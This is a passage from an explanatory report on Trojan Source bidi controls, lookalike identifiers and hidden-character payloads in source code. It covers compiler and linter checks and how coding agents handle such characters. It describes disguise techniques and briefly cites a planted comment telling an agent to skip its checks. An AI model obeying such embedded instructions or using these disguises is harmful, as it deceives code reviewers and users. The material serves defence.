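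| Name | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "c" in main.c | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| False "isspace" in bad_stdlib.c | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| False "exp" in bad_stdlib.c | Missed | Missed | Reported |
| Latin "c" in bad_stdlib.c | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |

Type I finds only the two variables in "main.c". Type II also finds the false "isspace", because "main.c" contains the real name. It misses the false "exp" because neither file contains the real name and Type II doesn't read the library. Type III finds both false functions, because "bad_stdlib.c" includes the library files that declare the real ones.

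The last row is a false alarm. The Latin "c" in "bad_stdlib.c" resembles the Cyrillic one in "main.c", but no part of the program can use both. Leroy and Davis are not very concerned about such alarms, because in practice these pairs are still likely to be mistakes or attempts to deceive. They also think type II will rarely miss a fake library function that matters, because a project that uses the real function has its name somewhere in the code.

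An agent can run a type II check with little more than a program that splits code into tokens. For a type III check, it needs to know which names are visible at each point in the code, so it usually has to rely on the compiler.

### What compilers and linters report

The Rust compiler, rustc, has the widest set of built-in checks. Rust's *Warn-by-default Lints* includes the confusable-name check, which Leroy and Davis described in January 2024 as a type II check. It covers one crate (Rust's unit of compilation) at a time, so it can miss a lookalike of a library function whose name doesn't appear in the crate. The Rust proposal that introduced the check made it a warning instead of an error and described it as a way to detect accidental misspellings and deliberate attacks.

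By default, rustc also warns about uncommon characters in names and about lookalikes from another script. The lookalike warning appears only when every character the crate uses from that script is a lookalike. If the crate also contains plainly Russian names, for example, rustc treats the Cyrillic as intentional and gives no warning. This reduces false alarms for Russian programmers, but it also means they aren't warned when a lookalike is a mistake.

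Rust treats bidi controls in comments and strings as errors by default, and its *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT* gives Trojan Source as the reason. The error message, which Debian reproduces in its copy of the compiler's tests, names each code point and marks its position. Unlike the token check in UTS #55, Rust's check also rejects controls that are properly closed. According to Rust's source code, the check covers nine controls but not the right-to-left mark, so it doesn't catch the marks that make a left shift look like a right shift.

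Cargo, Rust's package manager, has similar checks for the file that describes a package. Lo (2026), in *Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints*, kept the checks for comments and strings separate because these characters can be legitimate in a string.

GCC's "-Wbidi-chars" option checks for direction controls in C and C++. The manual entry in GCC's *libcpp* patch from 2021 lists three levels. The default, "unpaired", warns about unclosed controls, "any" warns about all controls, and "none" turns the warning off. The default is close to the UTS #55 check and also misses single marks. The option doesn't detect lookalike names.

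Early versions also checked escapes, codes such as "\u202D" that stand for a character without containing it. This caused false alarms in the office suite LibreOffice, which builds some strings from separate pieces and may open a direction control in one and close it in another. According to the commit message on Sourceware, the developers decided the risk was small because editors show an escape as plain text. As a result, GCC ignores escapes unless the user adds "ucn" to the option (Polacek, 2022, *preprocessor*).

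**clang-tidy**, a linter for C and C++, has separate checks for unclosed direction controls, right-to-left names and confusable names. Its developer, the LLVM Project (2022), gives the example of "foo" and a second name whose "f" is a bold mathematical letter. The confusable-name check, then called "misc-homoglyph", is now "misc-confusable-identifiers". These checks are not in the clang compiler, so a project gets their warnings only if it runs clang-tidy with them turned on.

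The check for right-to-left names reports that an identifier "has right-to-left codepoints". Every variable with a Hebrew or Arabic name fits that description, so a Hebrew-speaking team would probably have to turn the check off.

The analyzer for Google's programming language Dart reports direction controls in both comments and strings. If the programmer needs one in a string, the analyzer's documentation suggests writing it as an escape so that other people can see it.

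None of these checks detects variation selectors in a string, so a program with a hidden string like GlassWorm's could compile without a warning. An agent therefore needs to search for invisible characters itself, even when the build is clean.

### What the checks still miss

Names written entirely in one script are the hardest to judge. The false "isspace" contains only Cyrillic letters, so the mixed-script check accepts it, and a skeleton comparison reports it only if the real name is among the names it compares. UTS #39 describes a test for whether a word has a lookalike in another script, but warns that the test flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. The English word "scope" is one example, because someone can imitate it entirely in Cyrillic.

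The surrounding text can help show whether a lookalike is suspicious. In the Unicode Consortium's example of a web address, the Latin word "circle" is normal before ".com" and its Cyrillic imitation is normal before the Russian ending ".рф", but either one with the other's ending may be a trick. The rustc check for lookalikes from another script works similarly across a whole crate. It would warn about the false "isspace" in a crate with no other Cyrillic names, but not in one with Russian names.

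The lookalike table is also incomplete, because the Consortium has not examined rare and historic scripts as thoroughly as common ones. Leroy and Davis therefore recommend a separate warning for uncommon characters in names, which people who need those characters can turn off.

Detection is also harder for agents because they often read only part of a file, such as the changed lines or the area around a search result. Two lookalike names can be thousands of lines apart or in different files, so neither the model nor a script that checks only the excerpt can compare them. An excerpt may also begin in the middle of a long comment or string, and a tool that starts there can treat the text as code and misplace token boundaries.

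A script can scan every file in the project as stored on disk and return a short list of findings, even if the agent then reads only fifty lines of code. Outside libraries are harder to check because the agent may not have their source code. Without it, the agent can't rule out that a name in the project imitates one in a library.

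## Choosing whether to flag, refuse, normalize or preserve

When a coding agent finds a suspicious hidden or lookalike character, the best default is to leave it in place and tell the user. The agent should refuse to run or merge code that the character disguises, and should normalize the character only if the user asks for it or agrees to it. The agent need not mention characters that are plainly part of a word's spelling, such as the zero-width non-joiner in a Persian word.

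Most published advice on these characters is for developers of compilers, editors and review tools. Applying it to an agent takes some inference, because an agent may read, edit and run the same code within a few minutes.

### What each response does well, and how it fails

Flagging leaves the decision to the user, who is most likely to know the answer. An agent often can't tell whether a Cyrillic letter in a name is a trick or a typing mistake, but the user may remember who wrote the line and on what keyboard. A mistaken flag takes a little of the user's time but doesn't change the file.

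A flag fails when nobody acts on it. When Boucher and Anderson tested lookalike function names, the Rust compiler printed a warning and built the program anyway. If warnings are often about harmless text, people stop reading them or turn them off. An agent working unsupervised overnight may also run the code hours before anyone reads the flag.

Refusal can prevent harm that, unlike a bad merge, can't be undone, such as malware sending a user's password to a stranger. Boucher and Anderson suggest a form of refusal for build pipelines, the automated systems that turn source code into a finished product. The pipeline would scan the code before each build and stop if it found any bidi control or, in a looser version, only if it found an unclosed one.

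Refusal risks blocking legitimate work. The 2021 search of GitHub found about 82 harmless matches for every one that resembled Trojan Source. An agent that refused to touch any file with an unclosed control would mostly have turned away people whose translation tools had a bug. It would also have been useless to the developers of Slither, who keep a sample of the attack on purpose. A refusal should therefore cover only a single action. An agent that won't run a script can still explain it, search it, or help the user remove the hidden characters.

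Normalizing fixes the problem for everyone who opens the file later, including people whose editors show no warning. It sometimes carries little risk. For example, Boucher and Anderson found that C# accepts bidi controls inside variable names but ignores them, so removing one changes how the name looks but not which variable it refers to.

Leroy and Davis recommend that case-sensitive languages not ignore invisible characters when comparing names. In a language that follows this advice, deleting an invisible character from a name can break a reference or turn two variables into one.

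Normalization can also change what a sentence appears to say. Leroy and Davis describe an Arabic string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" and has a bidi control at each end. The sentence begins and ends with an English name, so without the controls an editor lays it out from left to right. An Arabic reader, starting from the right, then reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

Leroy and Davis advise that an editor should never remove an unexpected line break on its own, but can offer a command that converts all line breaks to one kind. The same distinction between automatic and requested changes suits an agent. It can strip characters when the user asks, but shouldn't do so silently while fixing an unrelated bug.

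The agent should preserve most of these characters, because most are harmless. Preserving them also keeps the agent's edits small and easy to check, and it keeps the evidence if a character turns out to be part of an attack.

Preserving invisible characters can also preserve an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a typo in a function where invisible characters make a commented-out administrator check look like working code. The agent corrects the typo, leaves every other character alone and reports that it has finished. The check still never runs, but the user now has more reason to trust the function because an agent has just worked on it.

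### Combining responses

Most of these failures come from using one response alone. If the agent in the last example had preserved the file and also flagged the comment, the user would have known about the disabled check and could have decided what to do.

An agent can also combine preserving and flagging with a narrow refusal. An agent that finds a GlassWorm-style decoder should decline to run it, leave the file as it is and report what it found. Deleting the invisible characters would make that copy harmless, but it would leave the decoder in place and remove the user's best clue to how the code arrived.

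An agent can replace an invisible character in a string with its escape sequence. This preserves the text that the program uses and normalizes the source code, so a reviewer can see that the character is there. The next part explains a drawback of this for Hebrew and Arabic.

One file may need several responses. In a Persian program, an agent can leave thousands of non-joiners alone without mentioning them, and flag the one between the "V" and "e" of "Version". The agent should flag a character before normalizing it, because a user who hears about a deletion afterwards has to search the project's history to see what the file contained.

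### The dispute over prohibition

Since 2021, security researchers, language developers and the Unicode Consortium have disagreed about whether source code should contain bidi controls. An agent's designers face a smaller version of this question, which is whether finding a bidi control is enough reason for the agent to refuse the task or delete it.

Boucher and Anderson say the simplest defence is for languages and compilers to ban bidirectional control characters completely. A program that needs to print one could produce it with an escape sequence. They acknowledge that a complete ban would penalize people with legitimate uses for these characters in comments, so they also propose a narrower ban on controls that are opened in a string or comment and never closed there. They want compilers to apply one of these defences by default, with a dedicated option to turn it off.

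A ban on bidi controls has to be complete to work. Solidity's compiler already rejected some of these controls before the Trojan Source research, but it accepted isolates, which set the direction of a stretch of text without affecting the text around it. Boucher and Anderson used isolates to carry out the attack.

Rust went further than a ban on unclosed bidirectional controls by rejecting closed ones too. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) announced the new compiler version on the day the attack became public. The group advises programmers who have a legitimate use for these characters to write them as escapes, and the compiler's error message suggests the right ones.

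The Rust compiler now rejects nine of these controls, but only five of all the packages published on crates.io up to 17 October 2021 contained any of them. Rejecting them would probably disrupt more projects elsewhere, since many Rust packages are libraries for other programmers and contain little translated text.

Leroy and Davis argue against a ban in UTS #55. They cite the needs of Hebrew and Arabic text and point out that code can mislead without any controls, as the Ada loop through the Hebrew alphabet does. Davis gives another example, in which two variable names consist of the same Latin letter, Hebrew letter and digit. The names look identical on screen, but two of the characters are swapped in the file. Leroy and Davis instead recommend editors that display code according to its structure, along with the warning about controls that affect other tokens.

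Boucher and Anderson report that the Java team considered the attack a problem for code editors, not for the language. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go language, argued that side more fully in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021). He points out that many programs besides compilers act on text files. They read build instructions, package lists and configuration files, and most of these files allow comments or quoted strings. When Rust's compiler began to reject bidi controls, the package manager Cargo still accepted them, and it got its own checks more than four years later.

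Cox would put the fix in editors and review tools because there are far fewer of them than programs that act on text. He also thinks a compiler ban would give a false sense of security, because anyone who can change a project's code has subtler ways to do damage. In his view, an editor that shows comments in a different colour is enough to expose the paper's examples. Boucher and Anderson found that some editors coloured some of the attacks strangely, but they expect that most developers wouldn't notice, let alone work out the cause.

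Boucher and Anderson argue for compiler checks by noting that C compilers already warn about "gets", a notoriously unsafe function. A compiler warning reaches everyone who builds the code, whatever editor they use. Leroy and Davis add that people often read code outside an editor, for example in error messages, emailed patches and lists of changes printed to a terminal. Compiler checks are more important with coding agents, since their users often read changes in a terminal or chat window.

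### Testing the positions on a Hebrew string

A Hebrew version of the YouTube sentence shows how these positions differ. It too begins and ends with an English name, so the translator adds a control at the start to set the direction and another at the end to close it. The table also covers the same string without its closing control, and a Hebrew sentence that ends in "C++" followed by a single left-to-right mark.

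| Position | Closed pair of controls | Closing control missing | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all bidi controls | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected if the ban includes marks |
| Ban unclosed controls | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| UTS #55 | Accepted | Accepted with a warning | Accepted |
| Rust compiler | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Java team | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

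The closed pair is harmless and correct, yet a complete ban and the Rust compiler both reject it. If the programmer follows Rust's advice and writes escapes, users of the program see the right sentence. But an editor shows the escapes as ordinary text and doesn't apply them, so in the source code the sentence seems to say that Google belongs to YouTube. This hinders a reviewer who can read Hebrew, though escapes help one who can't. Leroy and Davis describe the same display problem for the Arabic sentence. They conclude that the literal characters are more reliable, and suggest using them with an editor setting that shows invisible characters.

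When the closing control is missing, the Java team's position relies entirely on the editor, so a reviewer whose editor shows no sign of the control gets no help. Under UTS #55, the reviewer gets a warning, which they can ignore. The two bans and Rust stop the build.

The single mark is correct in the C++ sentence, and nearly every position allows it. But a single right-to-left mark can also make a failed run print "encountered 0 errors". A ban that exempts these marks to accommodate Hebrew won't catch that bug, so an agent has to check for it separately.

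The ban on unclosed controls does best on this test, because it accepts the correct Hebrew and rejects the string that can disturb code. Like UTS #55, it treats a closed control as harmless and an unclosed one as a problem, but the two differ on whether an unclosed control should stop the build. As a compromise, an agent can flag the unclosed control while it reads or edits, and refuse only when someone asks it to run or merge code that the control disguises.

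An agent also has to account for how the project's language handles bidi controls. In a Rust project, a Hebrew string with literal bidi controls won't compile under the default settings, so the agent should write the controls as escapes in any string it adds. In a Java project, it shouldn't assume from a successful build that anyone has checked for them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, and its latest version dates from 29 October 2026. The announcement of that version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Hidden characters usually create such a situation, because a user who asks for a bug fix rarely mentions invisible text.

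The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's release notes from the past fifteen months provide some of the relevant details.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of the Spec that told models to treat file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data by default, so that instructions inside them counted as information, not orders. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added in October 2025 that a tool output can sometimes have implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A project's style guide could qualify, but a comment in a suspicious file telling the agent to skip its checks could not, since the user would hardly want that.

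**Unrequested side effects.** Since September 2025, OpenAI has asked agents to stay within the scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. Agents should also prefer reversible actions, keep disruption small, and disclose anything irreversible. These rules count against stripping invisible characters from a whole project during a small bug fix. They favour preserving and flagging the characters, which lets the user decide what to do next. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI note that the October 2026 version revised the guidance on side effects.

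Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An agent that removes a character should therefore report the removal. If it has scanned only the changed lines, it shouldn't tell the user that the whole project is clean.

**Refusal.** In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to follow users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion". OpenAI adopted safe completion to make responses near a safety limit more helpful and more open about the limit. For a script with a hidden decoder, safe completion would mean declining to run it, explaining why and offering to examine it.

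Some of these rules come from 2025 versions, and their wording may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the general approach probably still holds.

OpenAI's release notes on the Spec from September 2025 to October 2026 don't mention invisible or lookalike characters, but the notes are short summaries, so the full document might. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Whether to keep an odd text-direction mark during a clean-up is one such case, and a developer would have to work out the answer from the general rules.

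A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Recommended responses by location and task

The table below gives a default response for a character that looks suspicious or has no clear purpose. If a character is an ordinary part of the surrounding text, the agent should always preserve it without comment.

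Entries marked P are based on published recommendations for compilers, editors, build pipelines or maintainers, not for agents. Entries marked I are inferred from general rules such as those in the Model Spec. A bidi control is "unclosed" if its effect continues past the end of its string or comment and into code. A build script is any file that specifies how a tool should install, build or configure the project.

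| Location | Explain the code | Edit nearby | Clean up | Review | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Flag (I) | Preserve (I) and flag (P) | Flag, then rename if the user agrees (I) | Flag (P) | Refuse if a lookalike disguises what runs (I) |
| String | Flag (I) | Preserve (I) and flag unclosed controls (P) | Preserve (I), or use escapes if the project requires them (P) | Flag unclosed controls (P) | Refuse if an unclosed control disguises code (P), or if the program decodes and runs hidden text (I) |
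| Comment | Flag (I) | Preserve (I) and flag unclosed controls (P) | Close unclosed controls (P) | Flag unclosed controls and false comment endings (P) | Refuse if an unclosed control disguises code (P) |
| Between tokens | Flag if the line is misleading (I) | Preserve (I) | Normalize with the UTS #55 method (P) | Flag if the UTS #55 method would change the line (P) | Refuse if the marks disguise what runs (I) |
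| Build script | Flag (I) | Preserve and flag (I) | Flag, then change it if the user agrees (I) | Flag bidi controls (P) | Refuse until the user has seen the flag (I) |

The first column is all inference, because the published advice doesn't cover explaining code to someone. The agent should flag the character because an explanation of the displayed code can be false. If a user asks what the diagonal loop does, "it clears the table" describes what the loop appears to do. A correct answer has to mention the Cyrillic letter, or the user will look at the code and conclude that the agent is wrong.

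An agent should flag a lookalike name as soon as it finds one while editing. Leroy and Davis want tools to catch these names in the editor, or at the latest during compilation. A later check doesn't help a programmer with a baffling error like the one caused by the Russian class name. An agent can waste time on the same kind of error by repeatedly "fixing" a reference that already looks correct.

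An agent should take particular care before deleting direction marks between tokens, because a mark with no visible effect now may be needed after a later edit. In Leroy and Davis's example, a statement that sets a variable with a Hebrew name to X displays correctly with or without a left-to-right mark after the name. If someone later changes "X" to "1 + X", an editor that treats the line as ordinary text displays the parts in the wrong order unless the mark is there. Their method for tidying marks therefore inserts it from the start.

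Cleaning up can therefore mean adding invisible characters. The same method closes unclosed controls in comments when code follows on the line. It also adds a control at the start of a comment that begins in Hebrew or Arabic, so the comment displays in the right direction. A user who asks for a clean-up may expect fewer invisible characters, so the agent should explain any increase.

Published advice on strings conflicts. The Rust Security Response WG and Boucher and Anderson recommend escapes, while Leroy and Davis prefer literal characters in text that mixes directions. The table's rule is to keep literal characters unless the project requires escapes, because this means fewer changes and suits people who can read the text.

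The entries for running code call for refusal in fewer cases than the advice they are based on. Boucher and Anderson recommend that a pipeline stop for any unclosed control. That is reasonable for a company about to release software, which has time to investigate each case. But an agent may run a project's tests dozens of times in an hour, and most unclosed controls are harmless mistakes. The agent should look at the line first, and refuse to run the code if the displayed version and the stored version do different things.

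Build scripts get the strictest treatment because they run with few checks. Cox points out that a compiler's rules don't apply to them, and a user who asks an agent to "install the project" may never read them. The Rust Security Response WG advises projects that contain other kinds of file, or that can't update their compiler, to search regularly for the nine controls in their own code and in the packages they depend on. A build script also rarely needs Hebrew text or direction marks, so a strict rule blocks less legitimate work here than in a translation file.

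### When a policy should change the answer

These are defaults, and a user or project can have good reasons to depart from them. A stricter policy is easier to handle than a looser one. If a project allows only English letters in names, a Cyrillic letter in a name is a mistake, and the agent can propose the correction without asking which alphabet the author meant. If a company's pipeline rejects every bidi control, the agent should use escapes in its own code, even where it would otherwise keep the literal characters.

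Loosening a policy should mean turning off a particular warning and leaving the others on. Scientific programs often use unusual mathematical symbols in names, and Leroy and Davis accept that some checks may have to be off in that field. But they want users to be able to turn off the warning about uncommon characters without losing the one about lookalike names. Similarly, a team that writes in Hebrew doesn't need every Hebrew name flagged, but it still needs a warning about an unclosed bidirectional control.

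Security projects need exceptions for particular folders. If a scanner's developers tell the agent that a folder contains attack samples, the agent should preserve those files exactly and stop flagging each invisible or lookalike character in them. The exception applies only to reading and editing files in that folder, and doesn't give the agent permission to run them.

The agent also has to consider where a policy comes from. Boucher and Anderson want a compiler's protection to stay on unless someone turns it off with a dedicated option. An agent could apply the same standard by accepting an exception only from the user, the developer who set the agent up, or a settings file already in the project. If a proposed change contains both invisible characters and a new rule that permits them, the agent should review the change under the old rules and flag the new rule.

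When users and developers disagree, OpenAI ranks the developer's instructions above the user's. So if a company has set up its agent never to run code with hidden text, an employee can't override that by asking. Without such a rule, a user who has read the flag can tell the agent to run the code. A malware analyst working on an isolated computer, for example, may want to see what the hidden program does.

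The agent should not treat a vague request as a policy. "Clean up this file" normally refers to layout and unused code, so the agent has no reason to delete the joiners from a Persian message. "Remove every non-ASCII character" is explicit, but the user may not realise that it would delete all the Persian text. The agent should point this out before making the change, then follow the user's decision.

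## Editing a file that contains them

An agent can accidentally change a character it means to preserve, because most edit tools require the model to retype part of the file. A reviewer may miss the change, since curly and straight apostrophes look much alike in many fonts and a deleted zero-width non-joiner leaves no gap between the letters.

### How an edit changes other characters

In a common design for edit tools, the model sends the text to find and the text to replace it with. It writes both token by token, so it retypes the file's text instead of copying it. If the model types a straight apostrophe where the file has a curly one, a tool that requires an exact match can't find the passage and reports an error. A tool that accepts approximate matches finds it, but may replace the curly apostrophe with a straight one.

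Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported both problems on its forum. In *Unicode apostrophes get replaced with ASCII apostrophes in all edits*, a user reports that every edit replaced all the curly apostrophes (U+2019) in their source files with straight ones (U+0027), even in unrelated code. The user had to reject hundreds of changes one by one. A listing of the stored bytes confirmed the replacement, since the apostrophe in "Let's" took up three bytes before the edit and one after.

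The model that wrote the edit isn't always the one that changed the characters. In *Cursor's apply model unexpectedly converts typographic quotes and apostrophes on existing code*, a user of an old version, 0.45.11, tried both Claude and OpenAI's o3-mini, and neither suggested any change to the affected lines. According to the title, the change came from the apply model, a second model that merges the first one's suggestion into the file.

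Written instructions seem to help only partly. Another user in that discussion added a rule against changing quotation marks, apparently without success. In *Inability to work with files with smart/curly quotes/apostrophes*, a user reports that instructions stopped Claude from changing apostrophes elsewhere in the file, but that edits to text containing a curly apostrophe still failed. OpenAI's model did write curly quotes, but Cursor then couldn't apply its changes. These complaints from a few users show that the fault happens, but not how often or whether current versions still have it.

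Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had similar trouble with tabs and spaces. In *Claude Code's Edit Tool Has a Tabs Problem*, a developer describes an edit that failed four times because the file was indented with tabs, the model typed spaces, and the edit tool required an exact match. The failures wasted time but left the file intact.

An unofficial analysis, *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, describes a looser rule for quotation marks. If the exact search fails, the tool searches again, treating curly and straight quotes as the same. It then converts the quotes in the new text to the file's style. This is safer than loose matching alone, but a line of code can contain both styles, such as straight quotes around a string that contains a curly apostrophe. A tool that restores a single style could still get some of them wrong.

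A formatter or the user may also have changed the file since the model read it. Rereading the file just before the edit reduces the risk of working from an old copy. Claude Code used to answer a second request for an unchanged file with a note that nothing had changed. According to its changelog, Anthropic removed that note on 3 November 2026, and the tool now returns the content again.

A changed character in a folder name can send an edit to the wrong place. *Cursor created duplicate directories with different Unicode apostrophe, causing silent write failures* describes a project in a folder with a curly apostrophe in its name. Cursor's writing tools changed the apostrophe to a straight one, created a second folder with that name, and reported success. Its reading tool still used the original folder, so the edits seemed to vanish. An agent can avoid this by copying the path from a directory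 listing instead of typing it.

**Formatting and saving.** After the model has finished its edit, a formatter may rewrite the whole file even if only one line changed, and an editor may convert line endings or add a byte order mark. Saving can also destroy text in files with an older encoding. In Latin-1, for example, "é" is a single byte that is not valid on its own in UTF-8, the usual encoding today. A tool that assumes UTF-8 may replace that byte with a generic "unknown" character and save the result. The original letter can then be recovered only from an earlier copy of the file.

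### Why normalization is risky

An agent can also damage a file by deliberately normalizing all of it to tidy it. UTS #55 advises that languages should not silently normalize the contents of strings. The same advice applies to agents, because a program may depend on the exact characters in a string.

An agent can break a program by applying NFKC to its source file. One example is a line of C# that Leroy and Davis use in the standard to illustrate a display problem. Its string holds a small table that maps special characters to plain equivalents, such as "①" to "1". NFKC would change the "①" to "1", so the table would map "1" to "1" and the program could no longer look up the circled digit.

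Neither NFC nor NFKC deletes a non-joiner. But for comparing names in case-insensitive languages, Leroy and Davis recommend a stronger transformation that ignores capitalization and invisible characters. This is suitable for a comparison because the program discards the result, but an agent that wrote it back into a Persian file would turn "up to date" into the name Behruz.

A change that no reader would notice can break software that compares text exactly. Some translation systems use the English message as the key for finding the translated one. If an agent replaces a curly apostrophe in the key with a straight one, the system finds no match and may show the message in English. Changing an apostrophe also changes the file's checksum, a short value calculated from its bytes. An installer that uses the checksum to confirm that nobody has altered the file may then reject it.

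Damage to test data is harder to spot, because the tests may still pass. Suppose a test checks that a search function treats the one-code-point and two-code-point spellings of "é" as equal. If an edit normalizes the file, both sides of the test contain the same spelling, and the test passes even if the function can't match the two spellings.

Normalizing a name can be harmless in one language and cause a bug in another. In Leroy and Davis's Python function, 𝒓 is meant to hold the distance and direction to a planet, and r is meant to hold only the distance. Python treats them as one variable, so the second value overwrites the first.

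If an agent applies NFKC to this Python file, the program behaves exactly as before, but the mistake becomes visible because the code now assigns to "r" twice. The right repair is to rename one of the variables, which no normalization form can do. In a language that compares names under NFC, 𝒓 and r are separate variables, so the original function works and applying NFKC would create the bug by merging them.

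Before normalizing names, an agent should check whether any two different names would become the same. Leroy and Davis recommend this kind of warning for languages that change their rules for comparing names, and it is just as useful when cleaning up a file.

### One edit from start to finish

A three-line program is written in a case-sensitive language that treats non-joiners in names as significant. Line 1 stores the installed version number in a variable called "Version". Line 2 is meant to check whether that variable equals 15 and, if it does, line 3 displays the Persian for "up to date". The Persian word contains the non-joiner it needs, but line 2 has a stray one between the "V" and the "e" of "Version". A user asks the agent to put a full stop after the message.

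1. **List the characters.** The agent runs a script on the stored file and finds two non-joiners. The one on line 3 is between Persian letters that would otherwise connect, so it belongs there. The one on line 2 is between Latin letters and has no purpose.
2. **Make the smallest possible edit.** The agent needs to add one character before the closing quotation mark on line 3. The quotation mark and the bracket after it occur together only once in the file. The agent can search for that pair and put the full stop in front of it, without retyping any Persian.
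3. **Compare the code points.** The agent lists the characters again and compares the whole file with the earlier version. The only difference should be one added full stop.
4. **Propose the clean-up separately.** The agent tells the user about the stray non-joiner on line 2 and offers to remove it.

The table lists the code points of the Persian string. The last column shows what the file would contain if the model had retyped the word and lost the non-joiner.

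| Position | Before | Correct edit | Faulty edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+0628 | U+0628 | U+0628 |
| 2 | U+0647 | U+0647 | U+0647 |
| 3 | U+200C | U+200C | U+0631 |
| 4 | U+0631 | U+0631 | U+0648 |
| 5 | U+0648 | U+0648 | U+0632 |
| 6 | U+0632 | U+0632 | U+002E |
| 7 | – | U+002E | – |

The faulty version has six code points, the same number as the original, because it gained a full stop and lost a non-joiner. Counting characters would miss the change, so the agent has to compare them in order.

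The correct edit may also look wrong. An editor that lays out strings from left to right puts the new full stop to the right of the Persian word, which is where a Persian sentence begins. If the program displays its messages from right to left, the user will see the full stop in the right place, at the end of the sentence. The agent shouldn't move it to make the source code look better.

The agent should commit the clean-up on line 2 separately, because it changes which variable the line refers to and the user asked only about punctuation. Before deleting the non-joiner, the agent should confirm that no other part of the program declares a variable with that character in its name. Here only "Version" is declared, so the program currently fails at line 2 and the deletion fixes it. A second comparison should show that the only change is one deleted code point, U+200C.

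In an ordinary diff, the old and new versions of line 2 will look identical, so the commit message has to name the character and its position. Otherwise, a reviewer may think the change is a mistake and undo it.

### Converting code to plain text

UTS #55 describes a method for tidying direction marks, called conversion to plain text, that is much less risky to run on a whole file than normalization. The converted program means the same as the original and looks the same in an editor that follows the standard. If the tool reports no errors, the code should also appear in the correct order as ordinary left-to-right text, with a few exceptions.

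The tool divides each line into units that the display must not split. A string has three units: the opening quotation mark, the contents and the closing quotation mark. After Hebrew or Arabic text, the tool inserts a left-to-right mark at the first position where the mark can't affect the program. For the Persian message, that position is just after the closing quotation mark, so all seven code points in the string stay unchanged.

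Conversion deletes both right-to-left marks from the Rust line where a left shift looks like a right shift. The program still shifts the number to the left, and the line now displays as a left shift. If a string contains an unclosed bidi control and more code follows on the line, the tool reports an error instead of changing the string, and a person has to decide what the string should contain.

Ada 2012 ignores direction marks between tokens, but Rust treats them as spaces. Before deleting a mark, a tool for Rust has to check that the mark isn't the only thing separating two words.

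Some strings contain code in a second language, and conversion doesn't fix the display order inside them. Leroy and Davis add an Arabic entry to the C# table that maps "①" to "1". The table is a string written in JSON, a common format for structured data. When the string is displayed as ordinary text, the Arabic entry reorders the text around it, so "1" looks like a key instead of a value. Strings that contain search patterns, web page markup or messages with placeholders for values have the same problem. An agent could sometimes convert the inner text separately, but only if the inner language also allows direction marks.

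An unmatched bracket can cause an error that the tool doesn't report. A C++ raw string ends with a closing bracket and a quotation mark. If the string contains Hebrew text with an unmatched opening bracket, the display algorithm may pair that bracket with the one that ends the string. The string then looks unfinished, although the compiler reads it correctly. Leroy and Davis suggest that tools apply the display algorithm to the converted line and look for pairs like this.

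The method also covers only code that runs from left to right. Some programmers prefer to view code from right to left, but numbers in right-to-left code would need stronger controls, which the method adds only in comments. Because the method deals only with direction, it would leave the stray non-joiner in "Version" and any Cyrillic lookalike unchanged.

### Escapes or literal characters in new code

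When an agent writes a new string, it can include an invisible character directly or write an escape such as "\u200C". Both give the program the same text wherever the language interprets escapes. In many plain text files and some kinds of string, escapes aren't interpreted, and the program's user would see the six characters of the escape on screen.

Escapes are easier to preserve than literal characters because they consist of ordinary letters and digits, which a model can retype accurately and a formatter is unlikely to remove. Reviewers can also see them, so they are the better choice for most test data, where the invisible character is the point of the test. If a test for a space-trimming function contains a literal zero width space, the next programmer may think the string is empty.

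In running text, escapes make words hard to read. If the agent writes the non-joiner in the Persian word as an escape, the escape's Latin characters split the word in two. An editor that treats the line as ordinary text then puts the first half on the left, so a Persian reader reads the halves in the wrong order. Leroy and Davis recommend that editors lay out the word as if the escape weren't there and show the escape at its proper place inside it, but an agent can't assume that its user has such an editor.

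Escaping every letter is worse. Leroy and Davis give an example in which three long escapes, each containing the full name of an Arabic letter, spell the Arabic word for Egypt. Few Arabic speakers would recognise the word in that form. Leroy and Davis suggest that editors offer a view of the string with each escape replaced by its character, which would also help with short escapes.

In new code, an agent should write a non-joiner literally where it is part of a word's spelling, and use escapes for invisible characters in tests. If the file already follows one convention, the agent should follow it. Converting a literal character to an escape changes the source text by design, so comparing the two versions of the file isn't enough. The agent should also list the code points of the string the program produces and confirm they are the same as before.

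### Characters that the tool adds

An unexpected character can also come from the agent's own software. In mid-2026, developers discovered that Claude Code was changing the apostrophe in the line of its system prompt that states today's date. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the software sends to the model before the user's messages.

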